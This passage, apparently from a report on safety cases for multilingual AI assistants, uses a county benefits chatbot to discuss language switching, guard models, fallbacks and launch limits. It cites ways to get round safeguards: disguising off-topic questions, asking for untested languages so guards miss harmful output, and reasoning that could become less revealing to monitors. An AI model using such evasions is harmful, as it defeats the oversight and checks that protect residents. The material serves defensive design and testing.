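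A model that rarely answers in an unrequested language on clean prompts may do so more often when other languages appear in the conversation. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports a near-perfect line-level pass rate for Llama 3.1 8B on the 2024 benchmark. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 500 English trivia questions, each preceded by a Hindi sentence telling it to ignore that sentence. The model used Hindi's Devanagari script in 58.2 per cent of its answers. Four other small models did so in at most 1.2 per cent, and Llama never answered in Chinese characters when the added sentence was in Chinese. These results suggest that the failure depends on the model and the language. They are weaker evidence that it is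 common now, because all five models date from 2023 or 2024.

The benefits assistant could meet the same conditions even if the resident enters no foreign text. Its index holds leaflets in English and Spanish, and a search for an English question may return a Spanish leaflet. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes experiments in which answers drifted from the intended language when the retrieved passages were in another. The agency can reduce this risk by searching only the leaflets in the language of the question.

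A model can reason in the wrong language even when it answers in the right one, so a check of the answers alone would miss the problem. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave eight open models maths problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty, with instructions to reason and answer in the language of the problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking kept at least 90 per cent of its answers in the right language even on the hardest problems, but it never reasoned in Arabic when the problem was in Arabic.

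Other models switched abruptly as the problems got harder. On Bengali problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned in Bengali 97.9 per cent of the time at the lowest difficulty level and 1.6 per cent at the next. The share of its answers in Bengali also fell, from 98.1 to 0.5 per cent, yet its accuracy rose from 47.5 to 50.9 per cent. The same model stayed consistent in English but not in French. Spanish was not among the eight languages tested, and the French result is a reason not to assume that the model would stay consistent in Spanish.

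There is less published detail about the largest commercial models. Anthropic lists "Unexpected language switching" among the case studies in one of its system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models). According to *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes more language mixing than in earlier models. Neither source includes a rate the agency could use.

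### Why models switch

One cause is training models to follow instructions using mostly English examples. Marchisio and colleagues found that, in six languages including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, Llama 2 had a line-level pass rate of 98.5 per cent before instruction tuning and 6.0 per cent after it. When they tuned an early version of Command R, English-only examples lowered its monolingual pass rate from 86.2 to 77.8 per cent, but a mixture with just 10 per cent multilingual data raised it to 98.3 per cent.

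Random sampling can also cause a language switch. Most products pick each next token at random from the few most likely candidates. If several are about equally likely, one from another language has a fair chance of being picked. In 15 Chinese answers from Command R, Marchisio and colleagues found nine places where English appeared. The model was choosing among 3.6 candidates on average at those places, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the explanation.

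Sampling is only part of the cause. When Zhang and colleagues examined such places in Qwen3-8B, the foreign token was the most probable candidate 57 per cent of the time. They attribute part of this to how the model scores tokens. It multiplies its internal state by a vector for each token, and a longer vector can produce a higher score even if the token fits the context less well. In Qwen3-8B, Chinese, Japanese and Latin-script tokens were far more likely to have very long vectors than tokens from less-resourced languages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, because both have long vectors.

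In reasoning models, another cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for a set format. The reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought.

This kind of reinforcement learning may favour language mixing because mixing helps the model reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces mixing to such training and reports that a model free to mix English and Chinese solved significantly more maths problems than one restricted to a single language. Son et al. (2026), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, also found deliberately mixed reasoning more effective than reasoning in one language.

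### Remedies and their costs

The easiest fix is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. Suppose the model has only two candidate words, and the one in the right language is four times as likely as the foreign one. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the foreign word 20 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the ratio of 4 becomes 4², or 16, and the chance falls to about 6 per cent. At 0, the model always picks the likeliest word. Moving from 1 to 0 raised Command R's word-level pass rate from 86.5 to 97.2 per cent in six languages that don't use Latin script. It barely helped Qwen3-8B, where the share of answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5 to 4.2 per cent, as one would expect if the foreign word is often the likeliest.

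Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, with the one in the wrong language marked as worse. Zhang and colleagues found that this tuning reduced language confusion but also lowered accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test, from 61.4 to 57.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 46.1 to 43.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

Their own method leaves the model unchanged and adds a small network that reads the model's internal state at each step, predicts which families of script should come next, and blocks tokens from the others. (They call it a gate, but it filters outputs, not inputs.) In Qwen3-8B, it cut the share of answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5 to 0.1 per cent and the share with stray Latin letters from 12.1 to 2.0 per cent, with no loss in translation quality. It also made the models less likely to use foreign words where they belong, such as in product names.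 It can't distinguish languages that share a script, such as English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, so it would do almost nothing for the benefits assistant.

For reasoning text, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero:

language reward = words of reasoning in the target language / all words of reasoning

DeepSeek-AI added a language score to the other rewards, equal here to the share of English words in the chain of thought. A 400-word chain of thought with 40 Chinese words and the rest in English scores 0.9. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a correct answer with half its reasoning in Chinese earns 1.5 in total, and a wrong one reasoned entirely in English earns 1. The reward therefore discourages mixing languages, but a correct answer with mixed-language reasoning still earns more than a wrong one with all-English reasoning.

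To measure how the language-consistency reward affects performance, DeepSeek-AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Consistency stayed stable with the reward but declined steadily during training without it. The model trained with the reward had comparable maths results and slightly worse coding results. Two other reasoning models, Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, also use such a reward, according to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026).

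### Checking each answer

None of these remedies guarantees the language of an answer, and most are available only to the model's provider. The agency can instead check each answer before the resident sees it. The product holds the answer, masks programme names and addresses, and runs a language detector over each sentence. If any sentence is in the wrong language, or the detector can't reliably identify its language, the product discards the answer and prompts the model to try again in the language of the question. After a second failure, a caseworker takes over. The product should also delete discarded answers from the conversation, since text in another language could influence later answers.

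An answer that passes the language check still has to go to the guard model, because the check shows only that the guard is working in a language the agency has tested.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on the language check. Suppose 0.5 per cent of answers to harmful English requests switch language unprompted, all of those are harmful, and the guard catches none of them. They add 0.5 percentage points to the product's failure rate, half of the 1 per cent that the agency's claim allows. A check that catches 90 per cent of them cuts this to 0.05 points. But an attacker who asks for Haitian Creole can make nearly every answer switch. If the guard also misses the English request, the same check lets through about 10 per cent of the harmful answers, ten times the limit.

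The agency should test the check mainly on requested switches, with varied wording and with requests late in a conversation. Unrequested switches need a larger sample because they are rare. If 0.5 per cent of answers switch language without a request, a test of 300 answers has a 22 per cent chance of containing none.

The agency's graders also need a rule for test answers in the wrong language. Marwah and colleagues found that automatic marking had failed 120 trivia answers that were correct but in Devanagari. A safety grader could make the more dangerous error of passing a harmful answer that it can't read. The agency should count an answer in the wrong language as a failure until someone who reads that language has judged it.

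### Whether reasoning must stay readable

Some developers use human reviewers or software to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of harmful plans. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a legibility score that drops to zero whenever the reasoning is in a different language from the prompt, even if the prompt is in Chinese and the reasoning is in English. According to the paper, a monitor should flag an unexpected switch as an anomaly, but the rule may not suit translation tasks or models that reason mainly in one language.

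For a safety case, the language the monitor can read matters more than the language of the prompt. If the agency's monitor works in English, it is acceptable for the model to reason about a Spanish question in English but not in Chinese. Like any other component, the monitor needs to be tested in the language it works in.

Requiring one reasoning language may lower accuracy on hard problems, and a provider that enforces it through a reward has to train on the reasoning text. Anthropic (2025) notes in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it has continued to refrain from such training. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to write reasoning that reveals less.

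The benefits assistant answers questions about leaflets and has little need for a reasoning monitor. The agency can leave the reasoning language unrestricted if it hides the reasoning from residents and its safety argument does not depend on anyone reading that reasoning.

### The output clause

The agency's scope statement currently promises "written answers in the language of the question". That doesn't say what happens when a resident asks for another language or the model switches by itself. A fuller clause would read:

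- *Answer language.* English for a question in English and Spanish for a question in Spanish. Names of programmes, people and places may stay in their original language.
- *Requested translation.* Out of scope for every language. Requests for Haitian Creole or any other excluded language go to a caseworker. A resident who asks in English for a Spanish answer, or the reverse, sees a prompt to put the question in that language.
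- *Checks.* The product checks the language of each complete answer and then runs the guard model on it. It shows no answer that fails either check or that the language detector can't place.
- *Reasoning text.* Hidden from residents, in any language. The safety case doesn't rely on it.
- *Evidence.* Tests of the output check on requested and unrequested switches: not yet done.

Translation between English and Spanish is banned, even though both languages are in scope, because in all 2,400 of the agency's tests the expected answer was in the language of the request. English requests with Spanish answers and Spanish requests with English answers are separate combinations. Bringing both into scope would take another 2,400 tests, at 300 for each of the four kinds of harmful request in each combination.

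## What the system does with inputs outside the scope

After the gate rejects a message, the product still has to respond to the resident. Engineers design driverless cars to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the shoulder. In a comparable safe state for the benefits assistant, the resident receives only answers that the safety case covers, and has a way to get help that they understand and can use before any deadline passes. A refusal alone meets only the first requirement. The scope statement sends most out-of-scope messages to a caseworker, but the agency has other options and will need some of them when no caseworker is free.

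### Declining, or asking for another language

The simplest fallback is a fixed message saying that the assistant can't answer in this language and giving another way to get help. A person should translate the message in advance, and the product should display it without involving the model, because a refusal that the model writes in Haitian Creole is also untested output. This fallback fails if the resident can't read the message, or if the other source of help has nobody who speaks their language.

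Choosing a language for the message is difficult when the gate has failed to identify the user's language. Detectors tend to label an unsupported language as one of its relatives, so a product that replies in the detected language might send French to a Haitian Creole speaker. The product can instead show the same short message in several languages, including the detected language, those the detector often confuses with it, and those most common in the county. Each version should appear under the language's own name, such as "Kreyòl ayisyen", with a button that plays it aloud.

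The product could also ask the resident to write again in English or Spanish. This works for someone who mixed the two languages, or whose ordinary Spanish the gate rejected by mistake. For someone who writes neither, it amounts to another refusal. Some residents will use a translation app, and the gate will accept the result as English, including any errors the app introduced. The request does not stop an attacker, who can easily switch languages.

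The closest evidence that a second attempt helps comes from speech. *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* tested Google Translate in five languages in 2023. The tool interpreted 76.1 per cent of Spanish paragraphs correctly on the first attempt, and at least 83.5 per cent in every language by the end. Later attempts therefore fixed at least 7 per cent of the Spanish paragraphs. But even in French, the best language, 4.6 per cent were still wrong at the end, so the product should ask for a second attempt once and then move to another fallback.

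### Translating in and out

Translation would let a resident keep using the assistant in Haitian Creole. The product would:

1. translate the message into English;
2. run the guard model on both the original and the translation;
3. give the assistant only the translation;
4. run the guard on the English answer;
5. translate the answer into Haitian Creole and show both versions.

Because the assistant sees only English, some of the agency's existing evidence still applies. The same is true when a transcript replaces a recording. The design assumes that translation into English preserves the question and any sign of harm, and that the reply is translated back accurately.

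Translating text into English before checking it for harm often works better than using a ready-made classifier in the original language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tested both approaches on toxic comments. The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best ready-made classifier in 13 of 16 languages. But translation did better in only three of the seven languages that had a classifier trained on the same kind of comments. Translation helped more in languages with plenty of data and good translation systems, so it may help least in the languages where the agency most needs it. The study did not cover Haitian Creole, and toxic comments differ from requests for help with fraud.

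Translation can also remove signs of harm. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared harm labels before and after translation. For Igbo, the labels agreed on 72.4 per cent of 163 samples. Translation changed 31 labels from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe. Those 14 were about 18 per cent of the samples first labelled harmful. For Swahili, the labels agreed on 83.1 per cent of samples, and about 9 per cent of those first labelled harmful changed to safe. These agreement rates don't measure whether either label was correct.

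*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) looks for harm that models miss in the original language. Five models classified Urdu social media posts, then classified their own English translations. Depending on the model, the label changed for 15.9 to 31.6 per cent of posts, and 2.4 to 9.9 per cent were labelled normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English. In a smaller check on 125 posts, 12.0 to 15.2 per cent of labels changed with Google Translate and 19.2 to 24.8 per cent with NLLB-200, an open translation model.

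Harm can be hidden in either the original or the translation, so the product should act if the guard flags either one, although this will also block more harmless messages. The product should also send a message to a caseworker if its translation is missing, because models with safety training sometimes refuse to translate harmful text. In Kara-Isitt and colleagues' main test, GPT-4o refused 23 of roughly 4,500 posts.

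The last step carries a different risk, because the guard has checked only the English answer. In a comparison of hospital discharge instructions translated into Haitian Creole, potentially clinically significant errors occurred at a rate of 33.3 per cent for ChatGPT, 23.3 per cent for Google Translate and 8.3 per cent for professional translators (Medical Xpress, 2024). The test used only 20 standard instructions, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics, and newer tools may do better. Results also vary by language and tool. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations into Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese, but Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate produced some potentially harmful output.

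Errors accumulate along the chain. If the first translation is right 95 per cent of the time, the English answer 98 per cent and the return translation 80 per cent (invented figures, assuming independent errors), the resident gets a correct answer about 74 per cent of the time. The agency would have to test the whole chain in Haitian Creole before relying on it, and a successful test would in effect extend the scope. Until then, a rough translation is more useful to the caseworkers, who can use it to spot urgent messages.

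### Fewer functions, or a stronger model

The product could still give limited help with an out-of-scope message, such as a menu of 40 answers, checked by a Haitian Creole speaker, about opening hours, deadlines and forms. A resident may choose the wrong answer or find none that fits, but the model can't compose a harmful one. This comes close to a safe state if every page also lets the resident contact a caseworker.

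Stricter guard thresholds are less dependable, because they can't help in a language where the guard gives harmful and harmless messages similar scores.

A stronger guard may help more, but size is a poor basis for choosing one. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's Amharic test, Nemotron 3.5 blocked noticeably more harmless steps than in English. Qwen 3.8, which is of similar size, blocked only 0.2 percentage points more and caught as many attacks as it did in English. The agency would need a similar comparison in Haitian Creole, with the harmful content itself in that language.

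Sending the message to a stronger assistant adds the risk of a fluent harmful answer where a weaker model would have written nothing usable. Escalation therefore leads to a safe state only if someone has tested the stronger assistant in the message's language.

### Handing over to a person

To hand over a conversation, the product has to save it, stop the assistant from replying, find someone who reads the language, and tell the resident when to expect an answer. The resident reaches a safe state when a caseworker accepts the conversation, not while the message sits in an unattended queue.

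Caseworker capacity limits this option. The illustrative gate with a threshold of 0.80 turned away 27,800 of every million messages. At six minutes each, those messages would take 2,780 hours. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would increase that to 6,820 hours, mostly for residents who wrote in English or Spanish.

Interpreters may also be slow to arrange. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* notes that hospitals can sometimes get a professional written translation within 90 to 120 minutes but more commonly wait several days. An agency that relies on handover needs a telephone interpreter or a duty rota for urgent cases, and a way to record that a resident asked for help before a deadline.

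### How well models obey a scope written in the prompt

A developer can build any of these fallbacks with little work by describing it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The agency might write, "If a message is not in English or Spanish, send only the referral message." *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models follow similar limits on subject matter.

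They set up 21 assistants, including one for scheduling medical appointments and one for human resources. Each system prompt listed permitted and forbidden tasks, gave a fixed refusal message and included examples. For each language, they tested every assistant on 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 general-knowledge questions outside it. Then they had a model rewrite the outside questions to look relevant while still asking for the same information. For each of six model families, the table shows results for the larger of the two models in the main comparison.

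| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused, English | Disguised questions refused, English | Disguised questions refused, Chinese | Disguised questions refused, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.2% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 18.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.4% | 35.8% | 45.5% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 20.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 76.4% | 89.9% | 96.8% |
| Phi-4 15B | 83.7% | 27.8% | 34.5% | 49.3% |
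| Qwen3 235B | 99.3% | 28.7% | 39.6% | 61.6% |

On average, these models refused 88 per cent of the plain questions in English but only 32 per cent of the disguised ones. They refused more of the disguised questions in Chinese (38 per cent) and Hindi (50 per cent). Some of that increase may reflect a general tendency to refuse. Mistral, for example, accepted only 49 per cent of legitimate questions in Hindi, down from 73 per cent in English. Such a tendency can't explain Qwen's result, since Qwen still accepted 98 per cent of legitimate questions in Hindi. The disguises may also have been less effective after translation.

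The leading commercial models did better in English, but their results varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99 per cent of disguised questions, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95 per cent, and GPT-5 refused 63 per cent. All three companies have since released newer models.

Answering one out-of-scope question also made the model more likely to answer the next. After Llama 3.3, acting as the human-resources assistant, had answered a disguised question, its refusal rate for further disguised questions fell from 68.9 to 2.8 per cent. The product should therefore remove any out-of-scope answer that gets through from the conversation before the model continues.

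Repeating the rules helped some models and made others refuse too much. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each user message telling the model to disregard the text above and return to its system prompt. In English, this raised Llama 3.3's refusal of disguised questions from 4.2 to 85.4 per cent and barely changed its acceptance of legitimate ones. In Hindi, Mistral's acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 66.6 to 18.6 per cent. (The starting figure differs from the 49 per cent above because the paper gives different baselines in its two comparisons.)

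These tests concern topics rather than languages, and a model may recognise Haitian Creole more easily than a disguised off-topic question. But they are still a good reason to put the gate and fallback in ordinary software and use the prompt only as an extra layer.

### A mathematical limit on out-of-scope answers

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Their method, VALID, pairs an ordinary model *L* with a small guide model *G* that has learned only from text in the permitted domain. When *L* proposes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the system compares how probable each model finds it. For an answer of *N* tokens, the system accepts it if

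log₂[*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)] ≤ *kN*

The developer chooses the limit *k*. If the answer fails, *L* tries again, up to *T* attempts in all, and then the system declines.

An accepted answer must satisfy *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*). The chance that the system produces that answer on one attempt can't exceed the right-hand side, so over *T* attempts

P(*y* | *x*) ≤ *T* × 2^(*kN*) × *G*(*y*)

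The guide does not receive the prompt as input, so rewording the prompt cannot raise this limit for a given answer. Suppose an answer has 10 tokens, *k* is 2, *T* is 3, and the guide gives each token a probability of 1/64. Then *G*(*y*) is 2⁻⁶⁰, and the limit is 3 × 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 3 in a trillion. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1/4, as it might for a familiar answer, the limit is 3, which has no effect because no probability exceeds 1.

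Enforcing the guarantee blocks some useful answers. Emde and colleagues built a medical question-answering system from Llama 3 8B and a guide with 184 million parameters. When they capped the probability of each answer in an off-topic test set at 1 in 100,000, the system wrongly rejected 15 per cent of medical answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 per cent, and a cap of 1 in 10 billion reduced it to 47.7 per cent.

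The cap applies to each answer separately and doesn't limit the total chance of getting a forbidden answer. If a trillion Haitian Creole answers were possible, each capped at a probability of 1 in 10 billion, the caps would add up to 100, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate a useful total, because nobody can list every forbidden answer.

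The method wasn't tested on languages, but it could plausibly help control which language the system answers in. A guide trained only on the agency's English and Spanish answers should assign a very low probability to Haitian Creole text. The agency would need clean training text and access to the main model's token probabilities, which a provider may not offer. A few Haitian Creole words in a long Spanish answer might still pass, because the test averages over the whole answer.

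The method can't replace the gate on inputs, because it could pass an English answer to a Haitian Creole question. It also doesn't check whether an answer is right for the question. In Emde and colleagues' example, "Once a year" is a sensible answer about how often to file tax returns and a terrible one about how often to shower, but the guide gives it the same score in both cases. For the benefits assistant, the method could supplement the check on output language, but it would still need ordinary tests.

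### Mixed messages and unfinished tasks

When a message is mostly in Spanish, the product should not answer the Spanish and ignore the rest, because the rest can change the meaning, as in "Quiero cancelar mi cita, but not the one on Friday" ("I want to cancel my appointment..."). Accepting every message that is at least 90 per cent Spanish would also let an attacker put the harmful part in the remaining tenth. Translating the message may not help either. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation is especially prone to errors and shifts in meaning with mixed-language text. The product should leave the original message in the text box so that the resident can edit it into one language, and offer a bilingual caseworker if they can't.

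An agent can also receive an out-of-scope message after it has begun to act. Suppose the agency later lets the assistant complete rent-support applications, and a resident switches to Haitian Creole halfway through one. The message might be a correction or a request to stop. The assistant should finish or undo any step that would leave a record half-written, save the application as a draft, and take no further action. It should then show a fixed message listing what it has and hasn't submitted, and pass the draft to a caseworker.

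Stopping can cause harm, for example when an unsent application misses a deadline. Before launch, the agency should decide for each action whether the assistant can pause, must undo its work, or needs a caseworker immediately. The same plan helps when a guard blocks an action, which can happen just because the request is in another language.

### Danger to life

The product should respond to a message suggesting danger to life without first applying the language gate. It can check every message for danger first, whatever its language, then send fixed emergency information and alert a person. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) includes a prompt with a similar order, which has a model classify a post as crisis, elevated or standard risk before replying, then follow the instructions for that level. The crisis level includes suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts. The agency would have to add other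 dangers, such as violence at home or a medical emergency.

Translation may lose less for this purpose than the harm-label comparisons suggest. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that models classified suicide risk in Levantine Arabic calls no worse from English translations of the transcripts than from the originals. The models had more difficulty with less severe suicidal thoughts than with high risk. Results from one Arabic variety are limited evidence for Haitian Creole, so the system should check both the original and a translation and raise an alert if either suggests danger.

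The agency can accept many false alarms here. Suppose 100 of a million messages a year suggest danger, and the check catches 90 of them but also flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. That makes about 5,090 alerts, of which fewer than 2 per cent are real. A person would review about 14 a day, which is manageable and much better than missing a real danger. The helpline study also warns that overall accuracy can hide the fact that a model flags nearly everyone or no one, so the agency should measure missed cases and false alarms separately.

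### Decisions for the benefits assistant

The product checks for danger first, then the input channel, then the language.

| Input | First response | If that doesn't work | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message suggesting danger to life | Show emergency contacts in several languages and alert the person on duty | Alert a second person within minutes and keep the contacts on screen | A person has reached the resident or the emergency services |
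| Photographed letter | Explain that the assistant can't read photos, and ask for the form number so that it can find the relevant leaflet | A caseworker reads the letter | The resident has the right leaflet or a caseworker has taken over |
| Message in Haitian Creole | Show the fixed message in Haitian Creole and other likely languages, and send the conversation to a caseworker who reads it | Arrange a call with an interpreter before any deadline | A caseworker or interpreter has taken over |
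| Spanish and English mix | Ask once for the message in one language | A bilingual caseworker replies | The gate has accepted the new message or a caseworker has taken over |

The agency has so far tested only the handover to caseworkers. It still needs to test the danger check and the fixed messages, including by asking Haitian Creole speakers what they would do after reading the messages. It should also run the trials at night and when every caseworker is busy, because these fallbacks are most likely to fail then.

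## Launches limited by country and language

Every message the gate rejects needs a fallback, and caseworkers can handle only a limited number. A developer may therefore want to limit who can use the product by launching it only in certain countries or only on devices set to certain languages. Apple, Meta and Google have all launched assistants this way. Most launch limits depend on a person's account, location or settings, none of which determines the language of the next message. The list of launch languages is therefore different from a declared scope, although it looks much like one.

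### The means of restriction

| Means | What it restricts | Can a user inside the limit still use another language? |
|---|---|---|
| Account country | People with an account from another country | Yes |
| Network location | Connections that appear to come from another country | Yes |
| App-store region | Who can download the app | Yes |
| Device language | Devices with menus in another language | Often, when typing; speech depends on the recogniser |
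| Feature flag | One function or channel, for chosen groups of users | Yes, through any channel that stays open |

An account's country normally stays the same when the account owner travels. Network location is estimated from the connection's internet address, so a virtual private network (VPN) can change it by routing traffic through another country. An app-store region controls downloads, but people who already have the app can usually keep using it abroad.

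Companies often combine these checks. In 2024, the first testers of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had to set their device's language to US English and its region to the United States. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Not Device Region Locked to US in Latest Betas* (2024) reported that Apple then dropped the region requirement but kept the language one. According to heise online's *Apple Intelligence*, testers also needed a US App Store account, and blocking by location at first made the features almost impossible to activate in the EU.

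Under Apple's current rule, a device bought in mainland China can't run Apple Intelligence. A device bought elsewhere loses the features only if its owner is in mainland China and also has a mainland Chinese account. The rule doesn't depend on language, and Apple Intelligence supports both simplified and traditional Chinese.

A feature flag is a software switch that turns a function on for some users and off for others. It can be a weak barrier if users can access it. For example, *Siri AI werkt wél op de Mac*, an article on the Dutch Apple news site iCulture, includes a command that let testers skip a waiting list by changing a flag on their own Mac. But flags work well for limiting channels, such as by hiding the upload button. Apple also sets language limits for each function. Its live translation covers 16 languages in text messages but only 10 in phone calls, counting the two forms of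 Chinese separately.

For the benefits assistant, location limits would keep out almost none of the Haitian Creole messages, because their writers live in the county. A device-language check would do little better. If 600 of every 1,000 residents who write in Haitian Creole have a phone with English menus (an invented figure), the check has a false acceptance rate of 60 per cent. The check would also turn away anyone who writes in English on a phone with French menus.

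A location limit can still reduce how often the assistant receives messages in untested languages. Suppose 20 per cent of messages would be out of scope if anyone in the country could use the assistant, but only 2 per cent if the agency admitted only county residents. The assistant would still be no safer in Haitian Creole, and an attacker who got in would have the same chance of success. A larger share of the gate's rejections would also be mistakes, because a smaller share of messages would be out of scope.

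### German and Dutch typed to an English assistant

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, on 8 June 2026 and said the first public version would be for devices set to English. Users in Germany and the Netherlands soon tried other languages on the Mac test version.

In August, the German site ifun reported in *Siri AI auf dem Mac* that Siri AI understood typed and spoken German and answered in German with the Mac and Siri both set to English. iCulture had found that Siri AI answered typed Dutch in Dutch, but spoken Dutch didn't work.

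These were informal trials of unfinished software, and iCulture expected Apple to switch the Dutch answers off. They show that the English setting did not by itself keep German or Dutch away from the model, but they don't show what happens in the finished product or how safely Siri AI answers in either language. Spoken Dutch failed only because Siri AI's recogniser didn't yet support it, and that protection would end as soon as Apple added the language.

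According to ifun, switching Siri to English on the Mac also switched it to English on the owner's iPhone, even with synchronisation turned off. German speakers could then use German with the new assistant on the Mac, where Apple didn't officially support it, but had to speak English to the old assistant on their phones.

### How Siri AI expanded

Siri AI became publicly available in English on 14 September 2026. French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish followed on 26 October, according to NDTV Profit's *What's Apple iOS 27.2 Update All About?* (2026). Apple planned to add traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year, according to an announcement quoted in Tsai's *Siri AI Adds Languages* (2026). Apple gave no date for German, as ifun's *Siri AI* points out.

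Access also depended on the user's country, even for supported languages. In early December, a person in Spain could use Siri AI in Spanish on a Mac but not on an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch, according to Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI*. A trial on one of Apple's home speakers was available only in English and only in eight countries, none of them in the EU. The whole assistant remained unavailable in China, and Apple cited regulatory requirements as the reason.

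Apple blames the EU limit on the Digital Markets Act, a law that requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would have to let any rival assistant read users' private data and control their other apps. It proposed introducing, over 18 months, an intermediary program to supervise that access, and says the European Commission rejected every proposal. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, replied that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

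Both sides therefore cite security, but their dispute is about what rival assistants may do on a phone, not how well Siri AI refuses harmful requests in Spanish. If poor refusals in Spanish were the reason for the restriction, Apple would have had the same reason to withhold Spanish from Macs in Spain and iPhones in Mexico.

Apple gave no reason for starting in English or for the order of the other languages. Siri AI has, or was due to get in 2026, ten of the 16 languages that Apple Intelligence supports. The other six are used mostly in places where Siri AI is restricted. Most speakers of Danish, Dutch, German, Italian and Swedish live in the EU, where Siri AI can't run on a phone, and most readers of simplified Chinese live in mainland China, where it isn't available at all.

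Apple Intelligence had earlier added languages in a different order from Siri AI. Apple (2025) scheduled German, Italian and simplified Chinese for the first group of new languages in April 2025, when iPhone users in the EU were also due to get their first access. Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese came in a later batch listed by 9to5Mac, but for Siri AI they came before German and Italian. A shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation, because German has at least as much as Turkish (resource classes 5 and 4). Market access fits both orders better, though the evidence is circumstantial and German may have done badly in tests that Apple hasn't published.

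### Meta AI and Bard

Meta brought its assistant, Meta AI, to 41 European countries and 21 overseas territories in March 2025. It launched in six languages and mostly handled text queries, according to Engadget's *Meta AI is coming to Europe this week*. The EU alone has 24 official languages, so many people who gained access had a first language that was not among the six. A list of supported languages doesn't show whether the assistant declined a question in Polish or tried to answer it.

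Meta said its assistant's European launch had taken longer because of Europe's "complex regulatory system". It had paused an earlier plan in 2024 after the Irish data protection authority asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. A month after the request, Meta withheld new models that handle images as well as text from Europe, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Meta said it aimed to bring the European assistant to parity with the American one.

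Google's Bard, which the company renamed Gemini in 2024, is an older example. Google launched it in English in March 2023 for users in the United States and the United Kingdom. In May, Google added Japanese and Korean and opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories. Bard did not support the main language of most of these places until July, when Google extended it to more than 40 languages and to the EU.

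### The reasons companies give

Of their reasons for limiting launches, Apple and Meta state regulation most clearly. They cite it to explain limits by country, but neither used it to explain which languages came first.

When Google expanded Bard in May 2023, it said it would keep to its standards for quality and local nuance. A company could meet this general commitment without testing whether its assistant refuses harmful requests in Japanese, since an assistant can write excellent Japanese and still comply with such requests.

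Apple and Meta did not say in these announcements that they chose the languages based on safety testing. They may have tested every language thoroughly, but an outsider can't infer from the lists which languages passed or failed.

Cost explains Apple's daily caps on functions that rely on its servers, including Siri AI. Apple plans to sell higher allowances. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* describes the caps as applying to requests that need Apple's cloud models, without linking them to language. The caps slow down an attacker who needs many attempts, in any language. Licensing doesn't explain any of the language lists either. The closest case is Apple's ChatGPT extension, which works only in regions where OpenAI offers ChatGPT.

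### When a launch limit enforces a scope

A launch limit can count as scope enforcement in a safety case if it meets three conditions:

1. *It follows the evidence.* The limit admits only languages and channels for which the developer has test results.
2. *It acts on the input itself as well as on the market.* The product checks the language and channel of each message, because an admitted user can change both.
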